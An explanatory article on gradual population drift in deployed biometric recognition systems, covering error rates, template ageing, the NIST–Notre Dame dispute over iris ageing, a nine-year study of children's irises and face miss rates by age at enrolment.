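# Gradual population drift and subgroup failure in long-lived deployed models

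## How recognition systems work and what can drift

Population drift is slow change in the people whom a deployed model serves. Those people age, newcomers join and others leave, while the model stays unchanged. Its error rate can then rise in a few groups while the overall rate hardly moves. Biometric recognition, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, has faced this problem for longer than most uses of machine learning.

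Suppose a border agency photographs a 14-year-old girl for its frequent-traveller scheme and stores a numerical description of her face. Ten years later, she stands at an automatic gate and a camera takes a new picture. The agency has not changed the software in that time. A short series of operations determines whether the gate opens.

### From photograph to decision

The first capture is her enrolment. A detector finds the face in the photograph, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called the template, which the agency keeps. At the gate, the same detector and network turn the new picture, called the probe, into a second list. The software compares the two lists and produces a comparison score that measures how similar they are. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system declares a match and the gate opens.

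The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software from developers around the world. Its report on differences between groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), points out that such software has no built-in information about any particular person. The developer trains a network on labelled photographs of other people, and the network then extracts identity-related information from faces it has usually never processed before. The only part of the system specific to this traveller is her template, which does not change as she ages.

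Nor is the score a probability. Each developer picks a scale, as Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, illustrated with two pictures of John Lennon about five years apart. One algorithm gave the pair 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. A score acquires its meaning from the threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy. (Iris systems usually measure dissimilarity, so there a low number means a match. The logic is otherwise the same.)

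If the gate's threshold is 3.0, the traveller could pass at 15, when she scored 3.9, but is refused at 24, when she scores 2.8, even though no component has broken. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to every comparison, whatever the camera, the surroundings or the person's demographic group. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe installed recognition software as "fixed and constant until upgraded", because training it on a customer's own data is rarely simple.

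### Verification, search and the four error rates

The gate performs one-to-one verification. The traveller claims an identity, and the software compares her only with that person's template. A one-to-many search uses no claimed identity. The software compares the probe with a gallery, the set of enrolled people, and returns everyone who scores high enough. The agency might run a search to check whether a new applicant has already enrolled under another name. Each task can go wrong in two ways, so there are four error rates.

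| Rate | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts | 10 of 1,000,000 comparisons: 1 in 100,000 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects | 30 of 2,000 comparisons: 1.5% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone anyway | 15 of 5,000 searches: 0.3% |
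| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Share of searches for people in the gallery that miss them | 80 of 4,000 searches: 2% |

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is one minus the FNIR, or 98% in the example. The traveller's rejection at 24 counts as one error in the FNMR. The agency could lower the threshold to 2.7, which would let her in and reduce the FNMR, but it would also let in every impostor who scores between 2.7 and 3.0, raising the FMR.

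The FPIR and FNIR are both measured per search, so a search that returns four strangers adds only one error to the FPIR. Under NIST's definition, a search adds to the FNIR if the right person scores below the threshold or ranks too low on the candidate list, or if the software crashes or finds no face in the picture.

A search gives chance many more opportunities than a verification does. If the software makes *N* independent comparisons, one for each person in the gallery, then

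FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*.

With an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is about 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 people, 9.5% for 100,000, and 63% for a million. Searches of large galleries therefore need far stricter thresholds. Grother and colleagues calculate that limiting false positives to one search in 400 in a gallery of 12 million requires an FMR of about one in five billion. The formula does not hold for algorithms that adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, or that search an index without making every comparison. Some of these keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows.

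In criminal investigations, the operator often sets the threshold to zero and asks for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. Every search for someone outside the gallery then returns candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by design, and the reviewer is responsible for avoiding false accusations.

Who suffers from an error depends on how the system is used. A traveller whom the gate wrongly rejects can try again or go to a staffed desk, and everyone involved can see the failure. A wrongly accepted impostor is a security problem for the agency. In a search for duplicate applications, a false positive can bring an innocent applicant under suspicion, while a miss helps the person committing fraud. Such a miss goes unnoticed because operators expect most searches to return nothing, so slow growth in the FNIR is much harder to detect than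 slow growth in the FNMR.

### Four sources of change

Several things could have brought the traveller's score down from 3.9 to 2.8, or changed the scheme's error rates around her.

A person's face may have changed since their template was made. *Biometric Ageing* (Grother, 2014), a talk on identity credentials, gives NIST's definition of ageing: irreversible changes to the healthy body part, or to the anatomy next to it, that make same-person scores fall steadily as the time between the two samples grows. "Irreversible" excludes a smile, a dim hall or dry winter skin, which may lower a score one day and not the next. "Healthy" excludes injury and disease, which can alter a face very quickly but affect few people. The definition includes neighbouring anatomy because a change near the iris, such as in how wide the eye opens, can stop the software from locating the iris accurately.

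Meanwhile the mix of people changes. The scheme may open to children, or its first members may retire and keep travelling. Error rates differ between groups, so the overall rate can move even when no single group's rate does. For searches the make-up of the gallery matters as well, since a false positive requires an enrolled stranger who resembles the probe. (A gallery that merely gets bigger, with every group's share unchanged, also produces more false positives. That is an effect of size, which the operator can estimate from the formula above.)

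The capture conditions may have changed too. Recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, expression, sharpness and resolution. If the agency replaces its gates with kiosks whose camera sits above a touchscreen, travellers will look down at the screen and tilt their heads outside the acceptable range. With a fixed threshold, a new camera generally changes both false positives and false negatives, and very poor images can even raise the similarity scores between different people.

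Falling behind newer software is different from drift, because the older software's own errors need not change. The two algorithms that matched the pair of Lennon pictures dated from 2024 and 2025, while two from 2014 failed to match them. An agency that kept its 2014 software would see no decline in its own figures and would discover the gap only by comparing that software with newer versions.

Population drift refers only to changes in the people. It can be composition change, in which a group's share of the users, the gallery or the people searched rises or falls, or within-group change, in which one group's error rate changes regardless of its share. New cameras and outdated software are not population drift, though a new camera can raise one group's errors and so look like drift in the statistics. The camera's installation date is often the best clue to whether it caused the increase.

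Whether a rise in errors counts as composition change or within-group change depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If everyone who enrolled at 14 forms one group, its error rate climbs each year as its members grow up, which is within-group change. If that group is also divided by years since enrolment, the error rate in each subgroup may stay constant while more people move into the ten-year subgroup. The same rejections then appear as composition change. Both descriptions are valid, but analysts have to state which one they use in a monitoring report.

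"Template ageing" means the rise in false rejections as time since enrolment grows. The international testing standard that Grother quotes attributes this rise to changes in the biometric pattern, its presentation and the sensor, so a count of rejections after ten years may include the effects of a new camera as well as those of older faces.

### Age and ageing

An age effect is a difference in error rates between people of different ages, regardless of the time since enrolment. For example, people over 70 may have more false rejections than 40-year-olds even when every template is a day old. Ageing concerns the time between the enrolment sample and the sample compared with it. Re-enrolment shortens that time by replacing the old template with one from a new sample, but it doesn't remove the age effect. Even if a scheme re-enrolled every member each morning, its error rates would still shift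 as the membership grew older.

The two are hard to separate in data because a person's age at the check equals their age at enrolment plus the time elapsed, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. For example, the traveller and another 24-year-old who enrolled at 23 have the same present age but different elapsed times. Their ages at enrolment also differ, and a face at 14 has growth ahead of it that a face at 23 does not. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) instead holds elapsed time fixed and compares results for children who enrol at 5 and verify at 10 with results for those who enrol at 10 and verify at 15.

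Grother sets out the possible models in order of difficulty. The simplest is a straight line,

accuracy = *a* − *b*Δ*T*,

where Δ*T* is the time since enrolment and *b* is a rate of ageing common to everyone. A better model lets accuracy depend on age at enrolment as well as on Δ*T*, since children change quickly. The line may also need to bend. And each person may have a rate of their own, in which case a study needs repeated samples from the same individuals, and a single average slope will describe some of them badly.

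### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine learning has its own vocabulary for changes of this sort. Write *X* for a model's input and *Y* for the true answer. The data that the model meets follow a joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) P(*X*).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. This can happen when a weather model trained in autumn is used in winter. In concept drift, P(*Y* | *X*) itself changes. For example, a new strain may appear, so that symptoms a diagnostic model learned to associate with one disease now point to another. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call these "virtual" and "real" drift, respectively, and note that they often occur together.

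In recognition, *Y* is whether two samples come from the same person. Whether ageing counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on how *X* is defined. If *X* is the pair of images, ageing is mostly covariate shift, because the system receives more pairs taken ten years apart but the right answer for any given pair has not changed. If *X* is the comparison score, ageing is concept drift. Suppose that in the scheme's first year 40 attempts score close to 2.8, 20 from impostors and 20 from genuine travellers. Ten years later there are still 20 impostors near that score, but ageing has raised the number of genuine travellers there to 200. The chance that a score of 2.8 belongs to the right person has risen from 50% to 91%, and the threshold still rejects them all. Defining *X* as the score is more useful for an operator, because the threshold is applied to scores rather than images.

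A change in the mix of people and a new camera both cause covariate shift in the images. Either can also change what a given score means across the whole user base, if the new people or images tend to score differently from the old ones. Outdated software fits neither category because the data have not changed.

A third possibility is label shift, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines as a change in P(*Y*) while P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. At the gates, this would mean more or fewer impostors of the same kind as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that such a shift changes accuracy figures even when the classifier is unchanged. With an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 2%, overall accuracy is 98.0% when impostors make 1% of attempts and just under 99% when they make half. The FMR and FNMR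 stay the same because each counts errors within only one class. This is a good reason to report them separately and to distrust a single accuracy figure tracked over years.

These changes also differ in speed. In Khan and Sadaoui's terms, a new camera causes sudden drift and the seasons cause recurrent drift. Membership turnover causes gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes over. The ageing of a single face is closer to incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states with no clear boundary between old and new.

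### What makes biometric records useful evidence

Population drift is an old problem in statistics. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that in many, perhaps most, real problems, the cases a classifier is used on do not come from the same distribution as its training data. Measuring the effect of drift is harder, but biometrics has some advantages for doing so.

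In a recognition system, the correct answer does not change over time. A woman at a gate is the same person as the girl who enrolled years earlier, regardless of changes in medical knowledge or economic conditions. Identity records provide the correct answers on a large scale, but they contain mistakes. For example, if one person appears in a database under two names, a correct match between the two records is counted as a false positive.

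The records also span many years. NIST's mugshot collection allows searches with photographs taken up to 18 years after the first one, and *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) cites longitudinal studies of faces and fingerprints, which follow the same people over time. But in one enrolled set of 1.6 million people that Grother and colleagues describe, 80.1% had a single photograph, and the long histories belonged to people the police had arrested repeatedly.

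NIST has evaluated one-to-one face algorithms continuously since February 2017 and restarted its one-to-many tests a year later, using images that developers cannot obtain for training. It runs each algorithm exactly as submitted, so a tester can vary either the software or the age of the photographs while keeping the other fixed, which few operators of a live system can do. However, the algorithms are prototypes, and most of the photographs show cooperative people in front of a proper camera, so an agency needs its own logs to learn how recognition performs at its gates. Grother advised operators in 2014 to keep scores, identities, dates and demographic details for this purpose, and noted that the scores are useful even without the images.

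## Measuring template ageing and the dispute over the iris

A year of ageing usually changes a person's scores much less than they vary from day to day. The weather, the staff and the users' skill also change over the years, and some people never return to be measured again. Iris researchers met all of these difficulties, and two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether iris templates age.

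### A ratio for permanence

Harvey, Campbell and colleagues, in *Biometric Permanence*, proposed a measure that compares the share of genuine attempts a system accepts after a time Δ*t* with the share it accepts at enrolment:

permanence = (1 − FNMR after Δ*t*) / (1 − FNMR at enrolment).

Both error rates must be measured at the same FMR, since a lower threshold could otherwise hide the ageing. A permanence of 1 means no ageing, and a value near 0 means that almost nobody still matches their old template. If a system accepts 98% of genuine attempts at enrolment and 95% seven years later, permanence is 0.95/0.98, or 0.969.

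The permanence ratio can make a serious decline look mild. When the FNMR rises from 0.1% to 1%, the system rejects ten times as many genuine attempts, yet permanence falls only to 0.991. Anyone who reports the ratio should also give both error rates.

Measuring those rates over several years is harder than the formula suggests. Dry winter skin can lower every fingerprint score at one visit, and a new member of staff may be more careful about finger placement than the last one. Harvey and colleagues deal with this by collecting both a template and a probe from each person at every visit. They assume that the conditions at a visit add a fixed amount to every score involving a template from that visit, and another fixed amount to every score involving a probe from it. If *s*(*m*, *n*) is the average score of templates from visit *m* against probes from visit *n*, they calculate

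Δ*s* = ½ [*s*(*m*, *n*) + *s*(*n*, *m*) − *s*(*m*, *m*) − *s*(*n*, *n*)].

Each visit's template effect and probe effect appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

Suppose that seven years of ageing lowers scores from 60 to 58, and that dry weather at the second visit lowers the score of every probe taken then by another 3 points. Old templates against new probes then score 55, and new templates against old probes score 58. The same-visit scores are 60 at the first visit and 57 at the second. Comparing 60 with 55 suggests a loss of 5 points, while the formula gives ½ (55 + 58 − 60 − 57) = −2, the true loss. The formula cannot remove an effect specific to one pair of visits. People also tend to match best within the session in which they enrolled, so part of any measured loss may arise in the first few weeks.

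Harvey and colleagues first tried the method on simulated scores. Harvey, Campbell and Adler then applied it to real fingerprints in *Characterization of biometric template aging in a multi-year, multi-vendor longitudinal fingerprint matching*. They found that permanence after seven years ranged from 92.4% to 100%, depending on the device. The two devices at 100% separated genuine scores from impostor scores without error, so there were no errors from which to measure a decline. The researchers thought a larger group of people might have revealed a decline.

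### How slow drift becomes fast error growth

Scores can drift for years before rejections become noticeable. Suppose a system's genuine scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4. The FNMR is the share of genuine scores below the threshold, or Φ(4 − mean), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Fall in mean score | Mean | FNMR | Permanence |
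|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.13% | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.3% | 0.979 |
| 2 | 5 | 15.9% | 0.842 |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 0.501 |

The first point of drift adds about 2 rejections per 100 attempts, and the second adds almost 14. The scores fall at a steady rate, but each point of drift moves more of the distribution past the threshold than the last. A group whose scores fall twice as fast as everyone else's therefore has about seven times the rejection rate (15.9% against 2.3%).

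An average score can also hide the problem. If 5% of users lose 2 points and the rest lose nothing, the mean falls by only 0.1, well within the ordinary scatter. But the overall FNMR rises from 0.13% to 0.92%, and nearly all the extra rejections fall on that 5%.

Real scores are noisier than this. Many rejections come from a blink, a blurred picture or software that misplaces the edge of the iris, and these can happen the day after enrolment. A study that counts rejections needs a way to separate these from the ones caused by drift.

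### A line for each eye

A simple way to look for drift is to plot everyone's scores against time since enrolment and fit a straight line, but the slope can have the wrong sign.

Suppose two travellers' scores each fall by 0.2 points a year. One enrolled with a poor picture, scores 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 in the first three years, and then stops using the gate. The other enrolled with a good picture, but before the agency began keeping logs, so the logs show only scores of 8.0, 7.8 and 7.6 in years six to eight. The best-fitting straight line through all six scores rises by 0.52 points a year, even though both travellers' scores are falling, because the later scores all come from the traveller who always scored higher.

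A mixed-effects model avoids this error by giving each person, or each eye, a line of its own:

score = (β₀ + *u*ᵢ) + (β₁ + *v*ᵢ) *T* + *e*.

Here *T* is the time since enrolment, β₀ is the average starting score and β₁ is the average change per unit of time. The terms *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are person *i*'s departures from those averages, and *e* is the scatter from one attempt to the next. In the example, the two travellers have very different values of *u* and the same slope of −0.2. Sixty scores from one frequent traveller carry less information than one score from each of 60 people, and the model accounts for this. Ordinary regression treats all the scores as independent, so it gives frequent travellers too much weight and makes the result look more certain than it is.

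The average slope β₁ can be close to zero even when a few people have steep slopes, so the spread of *v*ᵢ matters as much as the average to an operator worried about small groups.

### The first evidence against a permanent iris

Most iris software converts the texture of the iris into a string of bits. It scores each comparison by the Hamming distance, the share of bits on which the template and the probe disagree, so ageing raises the score. A 1994 patent described iris texture as essentially unchanging throughout life, and vendors advertised a single enrolment for a lifetime.

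*Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse in ICE* (Baker, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) tested that claim on images that the University of Notre Dame had collected under the protocol of the Iris Challenge Evaluation (ICE) 2006, a test of iris recognition software. The dataset contained 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people aged 22 to 56, all taken in one studio with one camera between 2004 and 2008. The study compared pairs of images taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart, excluding pairs from the same session.

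False rejections were higher for the older pairs with all three algorithms the researchers tried, by about 150%, 70% and 40%. Impostor scores did not change noticeably. The average genuine score was worse over the long interval for 42, 41 and 38 of the 46 irises with the three algorithms, and 34 irises got worse with all three, so a few unusual eyes could not have produced the pattern. The researchers had also screened the images by hand and discarded those with poor focus, heavy occlusion or badly drawn iris boundaries, so gross capture failures were an unlikely cause.

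Baker and colleagues then considered and rejected other explanations, including contact lenses, the camera, the lighting and how much of the iris the eyelids hid. Their test of pupil size is the least convincing. When a pupil widens, it squeezes the iris into a narrower ring, and the software only partly corrects for this. They compared the change in pupil size with the change in score for each iris, found a rank correlation of 0.217, and concluded that pupil size could not account for the effect. But a correlation across irises reflects only the differences between them. If all the pupils had changed by a similar amount, all the scores could have worsened without much correlation.

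A later Notre Dame study by Fenker and Bowyer attracted more attention. It reported that false rejections rose 153% over three years, from an FNMR of 9.6% to 24.3%, in data from 32 people. Both rates are very high for iris recognition. News stories reported that ageing eyes were defeating scanners, and US government agencies asked NIST to settle the matter.

### IREX VI

NIST responded with *IREX VI* (Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, 2013), which found no evidence of widespread ageing. The report relied mainly on the log of NEXUS, a Canadian border scheme whose paying members identify themselves at airport kiosks. The log held 5.7 million scores from about 350,000 people, but no images.

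Tabassi and colleagues based their best estimate of the ageing rate on a mixed-effects model fitted to 7,876 people who had used the kiosks at least forty times over four to nine years. The average Hamming distance rose by (8 ± 2) × 10⁻⁷ a day, or about 0.003 in ten years. One person's distances typically vary by 0.04 from use to use, and ageing at the estimated rate would take about 137 years to add that much. Changing the camera between enrolment and recognition added 0.05. Individual slopes varied symmetrically around the average, with roughly as many people improving as getting worse.

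A second dataset contained 3.5 million images of 622,464 people. Soldiers had photographed some of them during military encounters, and others used an access-control system. Tabassi and colleagues ran recent algorithms on these images and found no general upward trend over about six years. A small percentage of people had scores that worsened in a way consistent with ageing or disease. The researchers limited their conclusions to adults.

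They also reanalysed Notre Dame's images. Eight newer algorithms broadly reproduced the rise in errors over time, so old software had not caused it. In the 2008–2010 collection, however, the errors came from fewer than a third of the people, and pupils were generally smaller in 2010. When the researchers subtracted an amount proportional to the difference in pupil size, most of the apparent ageing disappeared.

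### The critique and NIST's reply

The University of Notre Dame objected within months. Its January 2014 announcement, *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging*, began with the definition of template ageing. NIST had used its own definition, limited to irreversible changes, instead of the broader one in the testing standard. The university conceded that both sides could therefore be right. In a 2014 conference talk, *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, Bowyer went further and called for NIST to withdraw the report and redo it. Bowyer and Ortiz published a critique, *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, in 2015. Grother, Matey and Quinn replied for NIST that year in *IREX VI*, a paper with the same short title as the report it defends.

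**Pupil dilation.** Bowyer fitted a straight line to Notre Dame's data and found that distances rose by 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ a day. Adding the difference in pupil size to the model cut the slope to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Bowyer argued that when time and pupil size change together, a regression can attribute some of the effect of ageing to pupil size. Ortiz, Bowyer and Flynn pointed out in *A Linear Regression Analysis of the Effects of Age Related Pupil Dilation* that pupils shrink throughout adult life, so a growing difference in dilation is a natural part of template ageing.

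NIST's reply on this point is strong. Grother and colleagues measured how the ratio of pupil radius to iris radius shrinks over a lifetime in the NEXUS data, and found a decline of 0.0143 a decade. In Notre Dame's collection, the median ratio fell by 0.09 between spring and autumn 2009. Natural shrinkage would take about 63 years to do the same, so something else, probably the room lighting, must have changed. They also left pupil size out of the NEXUS model, and the slope fell to a value indistinguishable from zero. It should have risen if pupil size had been absorbing the effect of ageing.

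Adjusting for pupil size does not fully resolve the dispute, because the slope that remained in Bowyer's model was still about 18 times NIST's estimate. Grother and colleagues object that the difference in dilation is a poor correction on its own, since very small and very large pupils give poor match scores even when dilation is the same in both images. They cite a separate re-analysis of Notre Dame's images, in which Mehrotra and colleagues attributed rejections to blur, noise and occlusion as well as dilation. The software rejected some images of a person but accepted others taken after a similar interval. Permanent damage to a template should not cause such intermittent failures. NIST's account is better supported for the 2008–2010 images, on which it concentrated, than for the earlier ones that Baker and colleagues used.

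The NEXUS log records only successful matches. As membership grew, the agency tightened its threshold from about 0.280 to 0.270, and NIST removed every score above 0.27 so that the early and late years would be comparable. Bowyer and Ortiz argued that cutting off the worst scores makes ageing look slower than it is.

They are right about the direction of the error. In the example with a threshold of 4, when the true mean falls from 7 to 5, the mean in a log of successful attempts falls only from 7.00 to 5.29, because the log omits the lowest scores. The measured slope is 14% too shallow. If the true mean falls to 4, half of all attempts are missing from the log and the error grows to 26%. An FNMR calculated from such a log would be zero every year, however many people the kiosks turned away.

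The error in the NEXUS estimate is probably small. Grother and colleagues noted that truncating Notre Dame's own data at 0.27 reduced its slope by only about 15%, from 3.5 to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ a day. They said they knew of no method for handling truncation within a mixed-effects model, and preferred a small known bias to a simple regression that might get the sign wrong. Even doubling NIST's rate would give an increase of only 0.006 in ten years. But this correction assumes that the people in the log are the right people to study.

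A member whom the kiosk rejects can try again, and the log used in IREX VI did not show which attempt had succeeded. Bowyer compared this to pushing harder on a door that fails to open. If people with ageing templates succeed only after opening their eyes wider or standing more carefully, their recorded scores will be better than those from their first attempts. Grother and colleagues replied that they wanted to know whether the iris could still be recognised, and that a tired traveller's careless first glance was irrelevant to that question.

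That is a fair answer to the anatomical question, but airport operators also need to know how many people need a second try. Later NEXUS logs include the attempt number, and scores are clearly worse on second attempts than on first attempts. Some of the people who fail once evidently have a problem that lasts longer than a blink, although the logs do not show that ageing causes it.

The kiosks stopped searching at the first enrolled iris that passed the threshold, so a few of the logged scores were false matches with another person's iris. Grother and colleagues put the number in the tens among 5.7 million scores. They found that the critics had overestimated it by multiplying by 14 a figure that already included that factor, so this objection can be dropped.

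The weakest part of NIST's best estimate is how its sample was selected. The 7,876 frequent travellers were about 2% of the people in the log, and each had used the system successfully at least forty times over at least four years. Tabassi and colleagues found that frequent users had distances about 0.02 lower than infrequent ones, several times the ten-year ageing effect they were trying to detect. If people improve with practice, that could also offset some of the ageing among frequent users.

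Grother and colleagues answered that a person who was "ageing out" of the system would show worsening scores before the last success. This is plausible for someone who begins with excellent scores and travels every month, but less so for someone who begins near the threshold. In the earlier example, a person with a mean score of 5 already fails 15.9% of the time, and losing one more point raises that to 50%. Such a traveller might go back to the staffed desk long before the fortieth success. The step that removed scores above 0.27 also removed 571 people from the data entirely. NIST's images from the military and access-control systems are a useful check, because researchers re-ran the matching and could count misses. However, those data also describe only people who were photographed again.

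The Notre Dame results rest on very few people. When NIST re-ran the 2004–2008 images, it compared every image with every other image of the same eye, which produced 1.3 million genuine scores from only 23 people. Repeated comparisons do not make those people more representative, and their 46 irises are not independent cases, since the same habits, health and lighting affect both of a person's eyes.

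NIST's much larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for the selection of users. Bowyer concluded that the NEXUS analysis could detect ageing but never rule it out. That is too strict, because an operator needs only an upper limit on the size of the effect, and several kinds of data suggest that the limit is low for the average adult over a decade. Those data provide much less evidence about the few whose scores worsened. Identity Week's *Iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016) reported that Ortiz and Bowyer studied a larger version of the logs and found so many uncontrolled influences, including location, season and lighting, that naming the cause of any trend would be speculation.

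The disagreement over definitions matters in practice because the remedy depends on the cause of the rejections. A new template will help if the texture of the iris has changed, but if the lighting in the hall is different, the agency should fix the lights, since a template made under today's lighting may fail again when the lighting next changes. Baker and colleagues showed that rejections can rise with time since enrolment, but not that the iris itself was responsible, and later evidence makes it unlikely that changes in the iris caused most of the rise.

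### Nine years of children's irises

Neither side had studied children. In *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (December 2025), Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers followed 276 children from schools in Potsdam, New York, who enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12. From 2016 to 2024 the researchers collected images 14 times with the same model of camera and obtained 18,318 usable images. The median child took part for 6.5 years, and the longest interval between images was 8.5 years.

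They kept each child's first images as the templates and compared all later images with them, as an agency would if it never re-enrolled anyone. They matched the images with VeriEye, a commercial program, and OpenIris, an open-source one. With thresholds set for an FMR of about 0.1%, VeriEye's FNMR rose from 0.10% in the early intervals to 0.20% in the late ones, and OpenIris's rose from 0.07% to 0.33%. One OpenIris FNMR for left eyes reached 2.42% at four years, but it came from 8 failures in 330 comparisons at a time when the pandemic had interrupted the study.

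The researchers chose the thresholds using the same children's data they used to measure the error rates, so those rates may be somewhat too low. OpenIris rejected 2.65% of genuine comparisons at its default threshold, which was intended for adults, and 0.29% at the new one.

To explain the increases, Venkataswamy and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models that included image quality and pupil size and gave each child a separate intercept and slope. Stable differences between children accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores. OpenIris distances rose by 0.023 to 0.028 over eight years, about half a standard deviation, and the researchers interpreted this as modest but real ageing. The daily rate is roughly ten times NIST's rate for adults, although the software, people and conditions all differed.

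VeriEye scores also fell, by 0.60 to 0.68 points a month. The researchers attributed this decline to the children's development, not to ageing of the templates themselves, partly because scores fell faster for children who enrolled young. In right eyes, the decline was 0.67 points a month slower for a child enrolled at 10 than for one enrolled at 4. The effect of elapsed time was also no longer distinguishable from zero once the model included age at enrolment and age at the later check.

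That last result is weak evidence because any two of the three variables determine the third. The researchers could fit the model only because ages were recorded in whole years and the collections were unevenly spaced, which left small mismatches between the variables. They acknowledged that the model breaks the usual statistical rules and used it only as a diagnostic.

Their other models show that the data can barely separate development from ageing. For left eyes, the slope of −0.60 points a month equals −7.2 points a year. When they replaced elapsed time with the number of years the child had aged, the slope was −7.29 points a year. For right eyes, it was about −8.2 points a year with either measure. The faster decline among younger children is good evidence that development matters, but an agency that keeps a 5-year-old's template faces the same falling scores whichever explanation it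 accepts.

Pupil size also mattered in this study. The headline dilation effect of 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations is for a change across the whole theoretical range, from identical pupils to completely different ones. A more realistic difference of 0.1 in the ratio of pupil to iris would lower VeriEye's scores by 36 to 44 points, about as much as four and a half to six years of elapsed time.

The failures were concentrated in 26 children, or 9.4% of the group. Blur, hair and half-closed eyes were common causes, and children who failed at one collection often succeeded at a later one. Old templates alone do not explain that pattern, but a small group had repeated trouble even though the average FNMR was low.

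### The people who are missing

All of these studies depend on people who returned. About 200 people took part in each phase of Harvey and colleagues' fingerprint study, but only a little over 70 took part in all four. In the children's study, 165 of the 276 children attended the final collection, and only 63 contributed comparisons at the longest interval. Such losses always reduce precision, and they cause survivorship bias when the people who leave would have had different scores from those who stay.

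Why people leave therefore matters more than how many leave. A child who moves to another school district probably leaves for reasons unrelated to the iris, and a child whom the software rejects can still attend the next session. But a traveller who keeps failing at a kiosk has a good reason to stop using it, and a log of successful matches omits those failures.

Suppose each of a scheme's 1,000 members would make one attempt this year. The FNMR is still 0.13% for 900 of them but has risen to 15.9% for the other 100, so the true overall rate is 1.7%. If 80 of those 100 have given up, the scheme measures an FNMR of only about 0.5% among the remaining 920. A mixed-effects model will correctly describe the members who remain, but it can account for those who left only if their earlier scores predict what happened next. If someone left after several unrecorded rejections, their recorded scores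 may show no sign of the problem.

An analyst can at least bound the effect of the missing members. The overall FNMR would be 0.44% if none of the 80 would have been rejected and 8.4% if all of them would have been. Narrowing that range requires records of failed attempts and of switches to the staffed desk, or a new test of some of the people who stopped coming.

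## How fast faces and fingerprints age, and for whom

A photograph of an adult's face usually stays searchable for more than ten years, but a young teenager's often does not. The broadest recent measurements come from Grother's June 2026 talk. NIST assembled a gallery of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group, from photographs of travellers arriving by air. It then ran 3.8 million searches with photographs taken 10 to 15 years after enrolment.

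A February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a US face-search company, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Men were easier to recognise than women at most ages, but harder if they had enrolled in their teens. A plausible reason is that boys reach puberty later than girls, so a 14-year-old boy's face has more growing left to do, and he may later grow a beard.

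### Miss rates by age at enrolment

The slides also include a table for a different algorithm, trueface_000, that breaks down the miss rate (FNIR) by age, sex and the rule for counting a miss. Under the first rule, a search fails if the right person is not the top candidate, whatever the score. Under the second, the right person must be among the top 50 candidates and score above a threshold, which NIST set to give an FPIR of 0.1% for men aged 30 to 45. Each cell below gives the miss rate after 10 years and then after 15.

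| Age at enrolment | Women, not top candidate | Men, not top candidate | Women, with threshold | Men, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | 8.6%, 7.7% | 10.9%, 15.9% | 25.7%, 27.6% | 48.7%, 56.5% |
| 16–18 | 6.8%, 7.3% | 5.9%, 6.9% | 20.5%, 18.4% | 32.2%, 40.0% |
| 19–21 | 4.9%, 4.9% | 2.2%, 1.9% | 16.1%, 17.6% | 17.2%, 23.0% |
| 22–30 | 2.9%, 3.2% | 1.1%, 0.9% | 10.2%, 13.7% | 6.9%, 10.7% |
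| 31–45 | 2.1%, 2.9% | 0.9%, 1.0% | 7.7%, 11.3% | 4.9%, 7.7% |
| 46–60 | 2.2%, 3.1% | 1.1%, 1.4% | 7.4%, 11.8% | 5.0%, 8.3% |
| Over 60 | 3.9%, 6.2% | 2.0%, 2.5% | 9.9%, 18.5% | 6.8%, 10.6% |

For boys, the miss rate depends heavily on whether a match must score above a threshold to count. Ten years after a boy enrols at age 13 to 15, the software still ranks him first among 1.6 million people in 89% of searches, so an investigator who reviews the candidates would usually see the right face. An automatic system that acts only on scores above the threshold would miss him almost half the time.

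Most of the loss for young teenagers happens within the first ten years. Over the next five years, the miss rate with a threshold rises only from 25.7% to 27.6% for girls who enrolled at 13 to 15. For boys it rises by 7.8 percentage points, against 2.8 points for men who enrolled at 31 to 45. If scores follow a normal distribution, those increases correspond to nearly equal falls in the average score, 0.20 standard deviations for the boys and 0.23 for the men. The boys are adults by then, and their faces seem to change at an ordinary adult rate. Their miss rate rises more because their scores are already closer to the threshold.

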